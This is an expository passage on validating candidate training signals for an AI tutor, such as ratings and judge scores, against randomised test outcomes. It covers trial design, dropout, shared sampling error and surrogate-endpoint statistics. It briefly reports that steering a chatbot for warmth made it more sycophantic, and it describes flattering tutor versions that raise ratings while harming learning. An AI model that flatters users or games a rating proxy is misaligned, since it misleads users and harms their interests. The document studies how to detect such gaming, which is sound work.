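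To vary the chatbot's warmth, the researchers added a *steering vector*, which is a list of numbers, to the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B while it wrote. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gave five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions, about 400 to each. The participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation they rated it from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. At the start and end of the month, they filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing.

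In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. The warm chatbots had become less engaging and the cold ones more so, each by a little under 0.2 points per session. Training data usually comes from people's first impressions, so it would exaggerate how much users like warmth in the long run.

Warmth also had no discernible psychosocial benefit over the month of conversation. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large benefit over four weeks unlikely for the average participant, but they don't rule out benefits or harms for a small group of vulnerable users. People with the warm versions felt 6 points more distress on a 100-point scale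 when their conversations ended for the week, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the warm and cold versions throughout the month. Helpfulness was therefore a less misleading proxy for psychosocial health than engagingness in this trial, because only engagingness suggested a benefit that did not occur. The researchers could make this comparison because they collected both kinds of rating.

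Testing five strengths also showed that engagingness was highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1, apparently because users found the trait too strong. A trial with two arms could have missed this. If a company tests an extreme version and finds that the signal falls, it shouldn't conclude that training won't change the trait, because training could settle on the moderate amount that users like best.

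Kirk and colleagues also checked that their arms would stay different. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Versions that relied on a written prompt moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered versions moved by less than 0.25. The tutor company should run a similar check. If it creates a strict tutor with a prompt, students may soon talk it out of being strict, and the trial would then compare two similar tutors.

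Steering for warmth also made the model more sycophantic, so the arms differed in more than one trait. This would be a serious problem for a researcher who wanted to measure the effect of warmth alone. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes an AI tutoring trial in which both groups had the same tutor and bank of problems, and only the order of the problems differed. Students whose problems adapted to their progress did better on the final exam. To validate a signal, however, a company can use arms that differ in several ways, as optimised versions of the model will.

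### Timing and marking the test

The company should schedule each student's test a fixed time after assignment. If it tests students four weeks after their last session instead, a student who gives up in the first week will sit the test earlier than one who continues to the end, and the arms may differ in how many students give up. The gap before the test also determines what the test measures. In the study by Bastani and colleagues, students sat an exam after practice sessions on the same material, so it measured what they could do on their own by then but not how much they would remember in a month.

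The test should use problems that the tutor has never shown, and students should take it in a room where they can't consult the tutor. Whoever marks the test should not know which arm a student was in. The language model that scores the sessions should not also mark the test. If that model scores long answers higher, a tutor that teaches students to write at length will raise both the signal and the outcome, and the company will mistake the model's bias for agreement between the two.

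A short test before the trial is worthwhile because it makes the estimates more precise and lets the company see which students were struggling at the start, in case the new tutor affects them differently.

### Comparisons that random assignment does not cover

Randomised trials can also produce data on groups to which people were not randomly assigned, and it is easy to treat comparisons between those groups as causal. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people had a single session and came back a month later. In that study, the warm versions of the chatbot had no clear effect on interest in future AI companionship, whereas a month of daily conversations raised it by 6 points. This suggests that repeated exposure matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, and they say that the comparison between the studies isn't causal. The timing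 also differed, since people with daily sessions answered right after the last one, while the others had gone a month without the chatbot. A cleaner design would randomly assign people to one session or twenty, and hold some of the single sessions at the end of the month.

In the trial reported in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had, and asked about loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. An engaging voice did no more harm than a neutral voice or text. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but longer use may not have been the cause, because participants chose how long to use it and lonely people may talk to it more.

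For the same reason, the tutor company should not compare heavy users of the new tutor with heavy users of the old one. The new tutor may change who becomes a heavy user. The company can safely compare everyone assigned to the new tutor with everyone assigned to the old one, whether or not they used it. Trial statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis.

A correlation within one arm is weaker evidence still. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, analyses 36,027 conversational turns from 52 people who used Replika, a companion chatbot, in a 21-day randomised trial. How much they liked the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. Liking and wellbeing were associated with largely separate features of the transcripts. For example, people who described the chatbot as close to them tended to like it more, while signs of distress went with falling self-esteem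 and worse social health.

The thesis concludes that satisfaction is not a reliable proxy for wellbeing. That may be right, but the sample was only 52 people. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.27. All 52 people used Replika, so the correlation is only across individuals, with no comparison between versions of the chatbot.

### Missing ratings

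Most users never rate anything. At Meta, about one reply in a thousand received a heart. If different kinds of people rate in each arm, the average rating can change even if nobody's opinion does.

Take an invented case with 1,000 students in each arm. In both arms, 700 students are content and would give 4.5 stars on average, and 300 are annoyed and would give 2.5. The true average is 3.9 in both. With the current tutor, a tenth of each group leaves a rating, so the company sees 3.9. The new tutor ends each session with a cheerful goodbye, which prompts a fifth of the content students to rate it but still only a tenth of the annoyed ones. The company now sees

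(140 × 4.5 + 30 × 2.5) / 170 ≈ 4.15 stars.

The rating has risen by a quarter of a star, and no student is any happier.

The remedy is to ask for a rating after a random sample of sessions, say one in ten, with the same wording in every arm, and to report the share of students who answered in each arm. Asking after every session would bring in more ratings but would probably annoy students. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests for feedback can disrupt users, so they looked for feedback in what users write anyway, such as a request to clarify. Using the content of this feedback to improve a model helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The company should therefore validate this kind of feedback as another candidate signal rather than simply use it to fill in the missing star ratings.

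If the company plans to train on the ratings that students volunteer, it should keep them as a separate signal in the trial, including those given as a cheerful goodbye, because training will use those too. To avoid missing values, the company can count five-star ratings per session, with an unrated session counting as zero. Every student then has a value for the signal, and the company can use the test scores to check whether the signal is any good.

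### Unequal dropout

People also disappear before the outcome arrives, and more of them may do so in one arm than in another. Suppose the new tutor has no effect on learning. Each arm has 500 strong students, who would score 75 on the test, and 500 weak ones, who would score 47, so both arms should average 61. If 100 of the weak students find the new tutor tiresome and never come back for the test, the new arm's average becomes

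(500 × 75 + 400 × 47) / 900 ≈ 62.6.

The company would see a gain of 1.6 points that comes entirely from losing weak students.

The best way to handle dropout is to reduce it. The company can hold the test in an ordinary lesson and invite every student, including those who stopped using the tutor weeks ago. Kirk and colleagues paid a fixed wage, with bonuses for completing weeks, and let people miss one session a week. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end. They then checked that dropout did not differ between arms.

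Another remedy is to give more weight to people who resemble those who left. In the example, 80% of the weak students in the new arm took the test, so the company can count each one who did as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 students. The 400 then stand in for 500, and the average returns to 61. Kirk and colleagues repeated their main analyses with such weights and reached the same conclusions. The method depends on knowing who was likely to leave. It works here only because the company tested students beforehand and the weak students who left were otherwise like the weak students who stayed.

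Without that assumption, the 100 missing students could have scored anything from 0 to 100, so the new arm's true average could lie between 56.3 and 66.3. That range is far wider than the 2-point effect the company is looking for.

Researchers can create the same problem by excluding people after assignment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. Their rules, fixed in advance, excluded pairs in which either side sent fewer than three messages. In the AI arm, 529 of 596 people remained, a loss of 11%. The human arm began with 1,069 people, about half of whom were there only to listen. Of the 535 or so who had come to share an experience, 415 remained, a loss of roughly 22%. The same rule can remove more people from one arm than the other, here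 perhaps because human listeners type more slowly. An analysis that includes everybody, however short their chat, would show how much the exclusions affect the results.

### Raters who know their arm

Another threat is that ratings can depend partly on whether people got the partner they wanted. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner and told them which one they had. Their main finding was that people rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had said they preferred the AI.

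The extra experiment in Cheng and colleagues' journal version shows the effect of a label even more directly. All the replies came from an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. The human label alone raised the signal, rated quality, by 0.64 points on the seven-point scale, about as much as flattery did in the first experiment. It also raised trust, but had no significant effect on the outcome, willingness to repair the conflict.

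The tutor company should give every version the same name and appearance, and never announce that some students have a "new" tutor. It can tell students and parents that it is comparing several versions, then explain the details when the trial ends. Cheng and colleagues similarly told participants afterwards that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance.

Students will still notice if their tutor praises everything. The company can't hide this and shouldn't want to, because their reaction to praise is part of what the trial measures. At the end, it can ask students which version they think they had and why. If most guess correctly because of a label or a rumour, the ratings are suspect, and the company will have to rely more on signals that don't depend on students' opinions, such as next-problem success. The company should also withhold the name of the arm from any language model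 that scores the sessions.

### Outcomes that are themselves questionnaires

Some outcomes, such as loneliness, are hard to measure except by asking people, but the same mood can affect both the rating and the questionnaire. For example, a student whom the tutor has just praised may give it five stars and also report having learned a lot. The two answers would agree even though the student might still fail the test.

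Kirk and colleagues tried to address this with a small behavioural test. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye used their own time for no extra money. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more distress about their conversations ending than those who left at once (66 points compared with 36). This is some evidence that the distress ratings were meaningful.

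However, people with warm chatbots reported more distress on the questionnaire, on average, than people with cold ones, but were not clearly more likely to say goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots and fairly common with the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% were left feeling worse about it. People can evidently say goodbye for reasons other than attachment, including politeness, so behavioural measures need interpretation too.

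If a company has to use a questionnaire as its outcome, it should choose one that other researchers have validated, send it out some days after the last session, and keep it separate from the screen where people rate the chatbot. It can also follow up a random subset of participants more thoroughly. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, could have contacted some participants two weeks later to ask whether they had apologised and, if both sides agreed, asked the other person too.

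### Fixing the outcome and analysis in advance

A trial with several signals and outcomes gives analysts many chances to find the result they hope for. Suppose the tutor company measures five outcomes on three dates, and the new tutor affects none of them. If the 15 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%. A manager who already likes a signal could then pick an outcome that agrees with it by chance.

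*Pre-registration* means publishing a dated plan before anyone sees the results. Tech & Learning describes Bastani and colleagues' trial as pre-registered and quotes one of the researchers, Alp Sungu, as saying he had expected GPT Tutor to beat the control group. It didn't, and a team that has publicly committed to judging the tutor by the exam cannot easily present the 127% gain during practice as its main result.

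For the tutor company, the plan might contain the following:

- *Outcome:* the score out of 100 on a written test, in class, 28 days after assignment.
- *Signals:* the average session rating, judge score and next-problem success, each over the first week and again over the fourth.
- *Comparison:* each version against the current tutor, among all students assigned, with an adjustment for the earlier test.
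- *Missing scores:* weights based on the earlier test, together with the highest and lowest results that the missing scores would allow.
- *Grounds for rejection:* the company will not train on a signal if any arm clearly raises it and clearly lowers test scores.

The last item is the hardest to agree on after the results are in, because by then someone will prefer a particular signal. The company should also write down how it will score the agreement between signal and outcome across the arms.

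Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, and they should report where they did. Kirk and colleagues had planned to compare warm and cold chatbots as two categories, but in their main analysis they fitted a curve through the five strengths. They also grouped their outcomes differently from the plan, which affects the correction for multiple comparisons. They disclosed both changes, checked the results against the original plan, and found the same pattern.

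## Estimating how well a signal tracks the outcome across experiments

A trial with two arms gives one estimated effect on the signal and one on the outcome, which isn't enough to show whether the ratio between them will hold for other changes. If the new tutor raises the session rating by 0.2 stars and the later test score by 2 points, the ratio is 10 test points per star. The company could calculate a ratio from any trial, and the next version of the tutor may have a different one.

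*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem using trials that compared two drug combinations for ovarian cancer. The signal was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the outcome was survival. In the two largest trials, the individual-level correlation between the two was 0.94 (95% interval 0.94 to 0.95). The ratio of the treatment effects was 0.65, with a much wider interval of 0.36 to 0.95. Using that ratio to predict the effect on survival in a new trial would mean drawing a line through zero and a single point.

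The problem is worse in their other example, a trial of interferon for an eye disease, where vision after six months was the signal and vision after a year was the outcome. The individual-level correlation was 0.74 (0.68 to 0.81), but the interval for the ratio of effects ran from −0.46 to 3.49. The trial gave a good estimate of how patients' early and late vision are correlated, but almost no information about how a treatment's effects on the two are related.

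Statisticians had already tried to assess signals using a single trial by calculating the proportion of the treatment effect that the signal explains. This compares the effect on the outcome before and after adjusting for the signal. In the ovarian cancer trials, the effect on survival was 0.149 before adjustment and −0.051 after it, so the calculated proportion was 1 − (−0.051 / 0.149) = 1.34, or 134%, even though a true proportion cannot exceed 100%.

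A general claim about a signal therefore needs many pairs of effects. They can come from an archive of past experiments or from one trial with many arms. Comparing eight new tutors with the current one gives eight pairs, although an unusually strong control group would lower the estimates for all eight. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have a large and representative archive of long experiments. Buyse and colleagues had only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two largest as a separate unit, which gave them 50 units. The tutor company could do the same with schools. This would show whether the relation holds for different students, but not whether it holds for different changes to the tutor, because every school would be testing the same change.

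### Correlation, slope and threshold

Suppose for now that the company knows the true effects of many versions of the tutor. Call a version's true effect on next-problem success s, in percentage points, and its true effect on the later test y, in points. Both average zero across versions. The standard deviation of s is 4, that of y is 2, and the *trial-level correlation* is 0.8:

ρ = Cov(s, y) / (SD(s) × SD(y)) = 0.8

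Its square is the *trial-level R²*, which Buyse and colleagues introduced for medical trials. Here it is 0.64, so a straight line through the effects on the signal accounts for 64% of the variation in the effects on the outcome. The *slope* of that line is

Cov(s, y) / Var(s) = 0.8 × 2 / 4 = 0.4 test points per percentage point.

The correlation measures how closely the versions follow the line, and the slope is the expected improvement in the outcome per unit of improvement in the signal. A signal can have a high correlation but a slope close to zero, so even a large gain in the signal would predict a trivial gain in learning.

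The *surrogate threshold effect* combines the two. It is the smallest effect on the signal that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome, meaning that the whole 95% prediction interval lies above zero. In the example, the effects on the test scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.64) = 1.2 points. The prediction for a new version is therefore 0.4s ± 1.96 × 1.2, and the lower end passes zero when

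s = 1.96 × 1.2 / 0.4 ≈ 5.9 percentage points.

Only about 7% of versions raise next-problem success by that much. For the others, the company couldn't be confident from the signal alone that students would learn more. If the correlation were 0.95, the threshold would fall to 2.6 points and about 26% of versions would pass it. Real thresholds are higher because the company also has to estimate the line and the new version's effect on the signal.

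A less demanding standard is whether the signal at least has the right direction. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula for this when the effects average zero and follow a normal distribution. The probability that two effects with correlation ρ have the same sign is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

The signal would point the wrong way for one version in five at a correlation of 0.8, and for one in ten at 0.95.

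All these numbers depend on which changes are in the archive. In the clarity and flattery example, the trial-level correlation between rating and learning is exactly 1 across the three versions that changed only clarity, but adding the flattering version lowers it to 0.37.

### How shared sampling error creates agreement

The company never sees true effects. It sees estimates, and each estimate includes sampling error:

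ŝ = s + e

ŷ = y + u

Here e is the sampling error in the effect on the signal, and u is the sampling error in the effect on the outcome. The errors are related because they come from the same students. If chance puts more able students in the new tutor's arm, the tutor's ratings and test scores will probably both look too good.

Multiplying out the covariance of the estimates gives four terms:

Cov(ŝ, ŷ) = Cov(s, y) + Cov(s, u) + Cov(e, y) + Cov(e, u)

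The two middle terms are zero, because the coin tosses that decide who gets which tutor have nothing to do with how good the tutors are. This leaves

Cov(ŝ, ŷ) = Cov(s, y) + Cov(e, u).

The observed covariance is the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the sampling errors. With n students in each of two arms, the error covariance is 2/n times the covariance of the signal and the outcome across individual students. It is positive whenever students who give high ratings also tend to do well on the test, regardless of what the tutor does.

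In *placebo experiments* (or A/A tests), both arms have the same tutor, so every true effect is zero and the estimated effects contain only sampling error. If the individual-level correlation between ratings and test scores is 0.4, the estimated effects on the two will also have a correlation of 0.4 across a long series of placebo experiments. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, notes that Meta's guidance to practitioners includes the same warning. Adding students to each experiment moves the estimates closer to zero, but their correlation stays at 0.4.

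Real archives mix true effects with sampling error. Suppose that the true effects of past versions have a standard deviation of 0.1 stars on the rating and 1 point on the test, with a correlation of 0.2. The true slope is then 2 test points per star. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star and individual test scores one of 20 points. The company has many experiments, all the same size, and it calculates the slope and correlation directly from the estimated effects:

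| Students per arm | Observed slope | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.7 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| 16,000 | 2.1 | 0.20 |
| True effects | 2.0 | 0.20 |

In the company's usage records, a student who gives one more star scores 0.4 × 20 / 1 = 8 points higher on average. The smaller the experiments, the closer the observed slope gets to 8, because sampling error reintroduces much of the misleading relation that the company randomised its students to avoid.

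The error can also reverse the sign of the estimated correlation. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more also buy more, but a clickbait headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. If the true correlation in the tutor example were −0.2 instead of 0.2, experiments with 250 students per arm would show a correlation of about +0.16.

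### Larger experiments

Larger experiments should reduce the problem shown in the table, because the error covariance is inversely proportional to the number of students, while the covariance of the true effects stays the same.

On online platforms, though, experiments may have to be very large, because most changes have tiny effects. Bibaut and colleagues plotted 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments, with a short-term measure on one axis and a long-term measure on the other. They also drew smaller random samples from the same experiments. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

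Running more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In the tutor example, a thousand experiments with 250 students per arm would give a slope very close to the biased value of 4.7. Bibaut and colleagues show that the standard regression method keeps this bias however many experiments a company adds, in the earlier paper that described the free-time problem in streaming.

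### Subtracting the error covariance

A company that can't enlarge its experiments can estimate the error covariance and subtract it, as Bibaut and colleagues do. For the tutor company with 1,000 students per arm, the procedure is as follows:

1. *Calculate the variances and covariance of the estimated effects across the archive.* Here the covariance is 0.036, the variance of the rating effects is 0.012 and the variance of the test effects is 1.8.
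2. *Calculate the same quantities across individual students within arms.* The covariance is 0.4 × 1 × 20 = 8, and the variances are 1 and 400.
3. *Multiply these by 4 and divide by the number of students in each experiment.* With 2,000 students, this gives 0.016, 0.002 and 0.8.
4. *Subtract.* The corrected covariance is 0.020, and the corrected variances are 0.010 and 1.0.
5. *Calculate the slope and correlation from the corrected numbers.* The slope is 0.020 / 0.010 = 2, and the correlation is 0.020 / √(0.010 × 1.0) = 0.2.

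The individual-level estimates in the second step are usually precise because a company can calculate them from its entire user base.

The simple version assumes that these individual-level numbers are the same in every experiment and every arm. They would differ if one trial covered only beginners and another only strong students. For this case, Bibaut and colleagues offer a *jackknife*, which multiplies each person's own data by an estimate calculated from everyone else in the experiment, so that the noise in one person's data never enters both factors. This requires data on every individual in every experiment and may be too slow for a large platform.

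When researchers at Netflix artificially shrank their experiments, subtraction reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. They measured that error against their own corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments, so the test shows that subtraction makes small experiments agree better with large ones, but it doesn't independently confirm that the estimate from the large ones is right.

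They also compared subtraction with *limited information maximum likelihood*, which fits a single line that all the true effects could lie on. In their simulations, this alternative was more precise when treatments affected the outcome only through the signals. When treatments also had direct effects that bypassed the signals, it could be extremely biased, while subtraction still recovered the slope. Subtraction is robust in this way only if the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the signal. Flattery violates that condition, because the versions that flatter most raise the rating most and also do the most direct harm. The corrected slope would still describe the archive accurately, but the company couldn't interpret it as the effect of a higher rating on learning.

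Subtracting sampling variance can also give impossible answers. When sampling error makes up nearly all the variation in the estimated effects, the company is subtracting one number from another that is almost the same, so the corrected variance can come out negative, which leaves the correlation undefined. If the corrected variance is positive but tiny, the correlation can exceed 1.

### Modelling the true effects

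Tripuraneni and colleagues, at Google, used a *hierarchical model*, which describes the true effects and the sampling errors separately. In its simplest form it has two levels:

(true effect on signal, true effect on outcome) ~ Normal(μ, Λ)

(estimated effects in experiment k) ~ Normal(true effects in experiment k, Ξ_k)

μ is the pair of average true effects and Λ (lambda) contains their variances and covariance, which is what the company wants to know. Ξ_k (xi) contains the variances and covariance of the sampling errors in experiment k, which the company can estimate from that experiment's users. Together the two levels imply that the estimated effects vary with covariance Λ + Ξ_k, the same sum as before. The computer then finds the values of Λ that fit the whole archive best.

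The team demonstrated the method on 1,500 synthetic experiments. The true effects on the signal and the outcome had a correlation of 0.2, while the sampling errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The estimated effects would therefore have a correlation of about (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53, and a company that relied on this figure would mistake a weak signal for a fairly good one. The model separated the true variation from the error. The researchers call the example exaggerated, but in their archive of 307 real experiments, the sampling errors of many signals had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome.

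A hierarchical model has two practical advantages over subtraction. It automatically gives more weight to large experiments, and it can't return a negative variance. However, a non-negative estimate can be falsely reassuring, because it depends heavily on the analyst's modelling assumptions when the data contain little information about the outcome's true variance.

The most important assumption is that all the experiments, including the next one, come from the same pool. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and won't suit every application, though they found no significant evidence against it in various checks on their archive. Sigerson and colleagues' experts pointed out that people often know how a new experiment differs from the old ones, and thought the forecast should be adjusted for that. The first tutor trained on ratings is an obvious case, since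 no earlier experiment in the archive tested a tutor trained that way.

### Splitting each experiment in half

The remaining remedy prevents the errors from being shared in the first place. The sampling errors are related because the company measures both effects on the same students, so it can measure them on different students instead. In each past experiment it does the following:

1. Split the students in each arm at random into halves A and B. With 1,000 students per arm, each half has 500 from the new tutor and 500 from the current one.
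2. Estimate the effect on the rating using only half A, and the effect on the test using only half B.
3. Calculate the covariance of these two estimates across all the experiments.
4. Swap the halves, calculate the covariance again and take the average.

An unusually able group in half A no longer affects the test scores in half B. The error covariance is zero by design, so the covariance between the two halves estimates the covariance of the true effects without any correction.

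The same device supplies the variances. The covariance between the rating effect in half A and the rating effect in half B estimates the variance of the true rating effects, because only the true effect is common to both halves. The same goes for the test. The split-half estimate of the trial-level correlation is then

Cov(ŝ_A, ŷ_B) / √(Cov(ŝ_A, ŝ_B) × Cov(ŷ_A, ŷ_B)).

If the company assigned whole classrooms to tutors, it must keep each classroom whole when it splits the data into halves. Otherwise, a class with an excellent teacher would have students in both halves, and the halves would again share an error.

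Bibaut and colleagues describe a version with more than two groups. With five, for instance, the company takes the outcome from one fifth of the users and the signal from the other four fifths, then rotates until each fifth has supplied the outcome once. The calculation needs only each fifth's averages, so a platform can store those when an experiment ends without needing to revisit the individual records.

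Splitting makes the estimates noisier, because each one uses only some of the people. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, calculated split-half agreement for 69 candidate signals in an archive of 262 experiments from a consumer platform. The results ranged from 0.15 to 1.43, and 16 were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He therefore used them only to rank the signals. The next section covers whether removing the shared error improves such a ranking.

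### Reliability and attenuation

Even when the sampling errors are independent, they still distort the correlation by making it too small. The size of this distortion depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in estimated effects that reflects true effects:

reliability = Var(true effects) / Var(estimated effects)

In the tutor example with 1,000 students per arm, the reliability of the rating effects is 0.010 / 0.012 ≈ 0.83, and the reliability of the test effects is 1.0 / 1.8 ≈ 0.56. A reliability of 1 means the company measures every effect exactly, and 0 means the differences between experiments are pure chance.

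Independent errors add nothing to the covariance, but they widen the spread of both sets of estimates. The correlation divides the covariance by those spreads, so it shrinks. This is called *attenuation*, and the formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of outcome).

Provenzano's archive shows how severe this can be. The outcome was profit during each experiment and the four weeks after it. Its reliability was only 0.104, the lowest of all 70 measures, even though the typical experiment had over two million customers per arm. The median reliability of the candidate signals was 0.759. If such a signal had a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and the errors were independent, the company would observe

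0.8 × √(0.759 × 0.104) ≈ 0.22.

An excellent signal would look almost useless. Provenzano suspects that low reliability is common among slow, important outcomes.

When both effects come from the same people, attenuation and shared error operate together. Write r_s and r_y for the two reliabilities and c for the correlation between the sampling errors. The full formula is

observed correlation = ρ × √(r_s × r_y) + c × √((1 − r_s) × (1 − r_y)).

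If the reliabilities stay the same but the errors have a correlation of 0.6, as they do for many signals at Google, the good signal would show a correlation of 0.22 + 0.28 = 0.50. A worthless signal with a true correlation of zero would still show 0.28 because of the correlated errors. That is higher than the 0.22 that the good signal would show with independent errors, so an observed correlation is hard to interpret without the reliabilities and the error correlation.

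The company can reverse the attenuation by dividing the observed correlation of 0.22 by √(0.759 × 0.104), which gives back 0.8. But this correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates, and Provenzano's 95% interval for the outcome's reliability ran from −0.27 to 0.32. A true reliability of 0.32 would give a corrected correlation of about 0.45, while 0.05 would give an impossible 1.15. With an outcome this noisy, the company can't tell from the archive whether a signal is mediocre or excellent.

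This also limits how much we can trust the evidence for subtraction. Provenzano reconstructed the simulations in which Bibaut and colleagues tested their correction and found outcome reliabilities between 0.976 and 0.999. Even if the correction is sound in theory, it may perform poorly on an archive like his.

When the company uses a validated signal to judge a new tutor, noise in the signal still matters, but noise in the outcome doesn't, because the company won't be measuring the outcome. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that the correlation between the estimated effect on the signal and the true effect on the outcome is ρ × √r_s, where r_s now refers to an experiment the size of the new tutor's. For the signal above, this is 0.8 × √0.759 ≈ 0.70.

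### Calibration and the Boston school lotteries

Forecasts can be too large or too small even when the trial-level correlation is high. In the aptitude example, the treatment effects were perfectly correlated across versions, yet the forecast from usage records was twice the actual gain. A *calibration test* checks for this error by comparing the actual difference in outcomes between randomly assigned groups with the forecast difference.

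*Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) applied such a test to measures of school quality. Many American school districts judge schools by their *value-added*, which is how much better their students score than students elsewhere, after adjusting for earlier test scores and characteristics such as family income. This adjustment may miss other influences on scores. For example, parents who care a lot about education may choose particular schools, and those schools would then get credit for what the parents did.

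Boston gave the researchers a way to find out. When a school there has more applicants than places, a random number often decides who gets an offer. The researchers calculated value-added from the records of 27,864 sixth-graders at 51 schools. For 28 schools, there were enough applicants whose offers depended on chance. The test then had three steps:

1. Work out how much an offer changed the value-added of the school that students went on to attend. This is the predicted gain.
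2. Work out how much an offer changed students' actual test scores.
3. Plot the actual gain against the predicted gain for each lottery, and estimate the slope of the line through zero.

They call this slope the *forecast coefficient*. If it is 1, students who win a place at a school with 0.2 more value-added do score 0.2 higher on average. If it is 0.5, only half of the predicted advantage is real. These are the results for sixth-grade mathematics, with standard errors in brackets:

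| How value-added was calculated | All lotteries | Without charter schools |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for earlier scores | 0.86 (0.08) | 0.55 (0.16) |
| Using growth in scores | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.68 (0.19) |

When all lotteries are included, both measures look well calibrated, and neither coefficient differs significantly from 1 at the 5% level. But much of this good calibration came from charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run, and which had large effects on scores. Among the other schools, only a half to two thirds of the predicted advantage appeared.

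Angrist and colleagues also found that the individual lotteries lay further from the line than sampling error alone could explain (p = 0.003 for the first measure and 0.006 for the second). Some schools were clearly better or worse than their value-added estimates. These errors partly cancelled out in the average, so a test of the forecast coefficient alone would have missed them.

The tutor company could run the same check by using its records to forecast each version's gain on the later test from the change in ratings, then comparing the forecast with the actual difference between the arms. It should also calculate the coefficient separately for different kinds of change, such as new explanations, new problems and versions trained on a signal. Otherwise, one group with large and predictable effects could make the signal look well calibrated for all of them, as the charter schools did for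 value-added.

Shared sampling error also affects this test, making the forecasts look better than they are. In the earlier table, the records predict 8 test points per star and the true slope is 2, so the forecast coefficient should be 0.25. With 250 students per arm, the company would get 4.7 / 8 ≈ 0.58. Angrist and colleagues point out that, in general, when random assignment barely changes the prediction, the coefficient moves towards 1 and the test becomes less likely to find a fault. They judged that this wasn't a concern for the full set of lotteries but might be one without the charter schools. However, a method less vulnerable to the problem gave almost the same coefficients.

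Value-added was still useful despite its bias. In simulations based on the Boston results, replacing the school it ranked lowest with an average one raised that school's students' scores by 0.24 standard deviations. A district that knew every school's true quality would have gained 0.37. The lottery results are unbiased but imprecise, and they cover only some schools. A weighted combination of these results with value-added, which is precise but biased, raised the gain by another 0.08. It also improved the estimates for schools without lotteries, because the other schools' lotteries showed how large the bias tends to be. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024) later developed further ways to use random assignment to measure schools that have places to spare, in *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*.

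The tutor company can combine its evidence in the same way. If it has test scores from a small trial of a new version, it can average the imprecise estimate of the actual gain with the precise forecast from the signal. It can give the forecast less weight the further past forecasts were from the randomised results.

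## Choosing between candidate signals

The tutor company has three candidate signals and could easily have thirty, because every pairing of a judge model with a rubric makes a new one. It will train on only one or a few, so knowing which signal is best matters more than knowing exactly how good each one is.

### Accurate estimates and correct rankings

The most accurate estimates don't always give the best ranking. Provenzano shows this with two candidates, A and B. A is the better signal, because its true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with those on the outcome, against 0.8 for B. A is also more closely related to the outcome across individual people, so its sampling errors have a larger covariance with the outcome's. The observed covariance is the sum of the two:

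| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Subtracting the error covariance gives the right answer on average, but the company still has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments. Even if it knows the error covariance exactly, the subtraction shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the uncertainty as large as before. To order A and B as reliably as before, the company needs a standard error four times smaller, which takes 4² = 16 times as many experiments. If the standard error of the gap is 0.4, A comes first about 98% of the time in the uncorrected figures and about 69% of the time in the corrected ones.

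In statistical terms, the correction reduces bias, which is one part of *estimation loss* (how far the estimates are from the truth), but increases *ranking loss* (how often the estimates put candidates in the wrong order). An error that is the same for every candidate affects the accuracy of the estimates but not their order.

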